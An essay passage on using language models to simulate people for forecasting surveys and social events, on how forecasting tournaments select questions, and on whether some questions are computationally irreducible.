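Some researchers hope to forecast social events by simulating the people involved. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model predicted participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. The figure fell to about 71 per cent when the model received only demographic information, such as age and sex, so much of the accuracy came from the interviews.

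In the same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. GPT-4 tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

Both studies tested individual responses to a survey or message, which require no long simulation. Forecasting an election campaign or a financial panic this way would require simulated people to react to one another over many rounds, as the visitors did in Music Lab. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a planetary-scale simulation of this kind, in which forecasters could combine their predictions into complete scenarios. It acknowledges that errors in simulating societies grow over time, partly because people respond to what they expect others to do. The proposal is not evidence that such a system would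 predict accurately.

### What people choose to ask

Tournament organizers filter their questions. Karger and colleagues remove those that a language model judges to be low quality, and favour markets with a lot of trading. Organizers also need questions that events will answer. If only a long computation could answer a question, they could not score the entries until somebody had finished the computation. Irreducible questions may therefore be scarce in tournaments because nobody submits them or because organizers leave them out.

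The same selection happens outside tournaments. People rarely pay for an answer they think they can't get, and a more capable AI may change which answers they think they can get. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, but that other customers want to know how regulations might develop or which medical treatments to fund. The most advanced systems can also write their own questions about the future and answer them.

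Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes growing interest in conditional questions, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasting questions. A new policy may have no close precedent for calculating a base rate, which makes simulation more attractive, but the simulation's accuracy is limited by its assumptions about how people will respond.

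The share could also differ greatly between AI systems. A predictor that advises an investor would mostly get questions like those in the tournaments. One that checks every program an AI agent is about to run would constantly get questions about exactly specified processes. Most of these might be answerable by reading the code without running the program, but nobody has published a count.

A useful survey would have to sample the questions put to particular systems and test each one against the four premises. Some material for such a survey already exists. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning three companies' AI systems gave for their forecasts. Reviewers could use such records to see where a forecaster lacked information and where simulation might have helped.

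Showing that a question has no shortcut would be harder, since a good approximation might be enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that, for many problems, working out how good an approximation can be and how much computation it needs may itself be computationally irreducible. For some questions, then, reviewers might have no quicker way to learn whether a good shortcut exists than to try candidates one by one.
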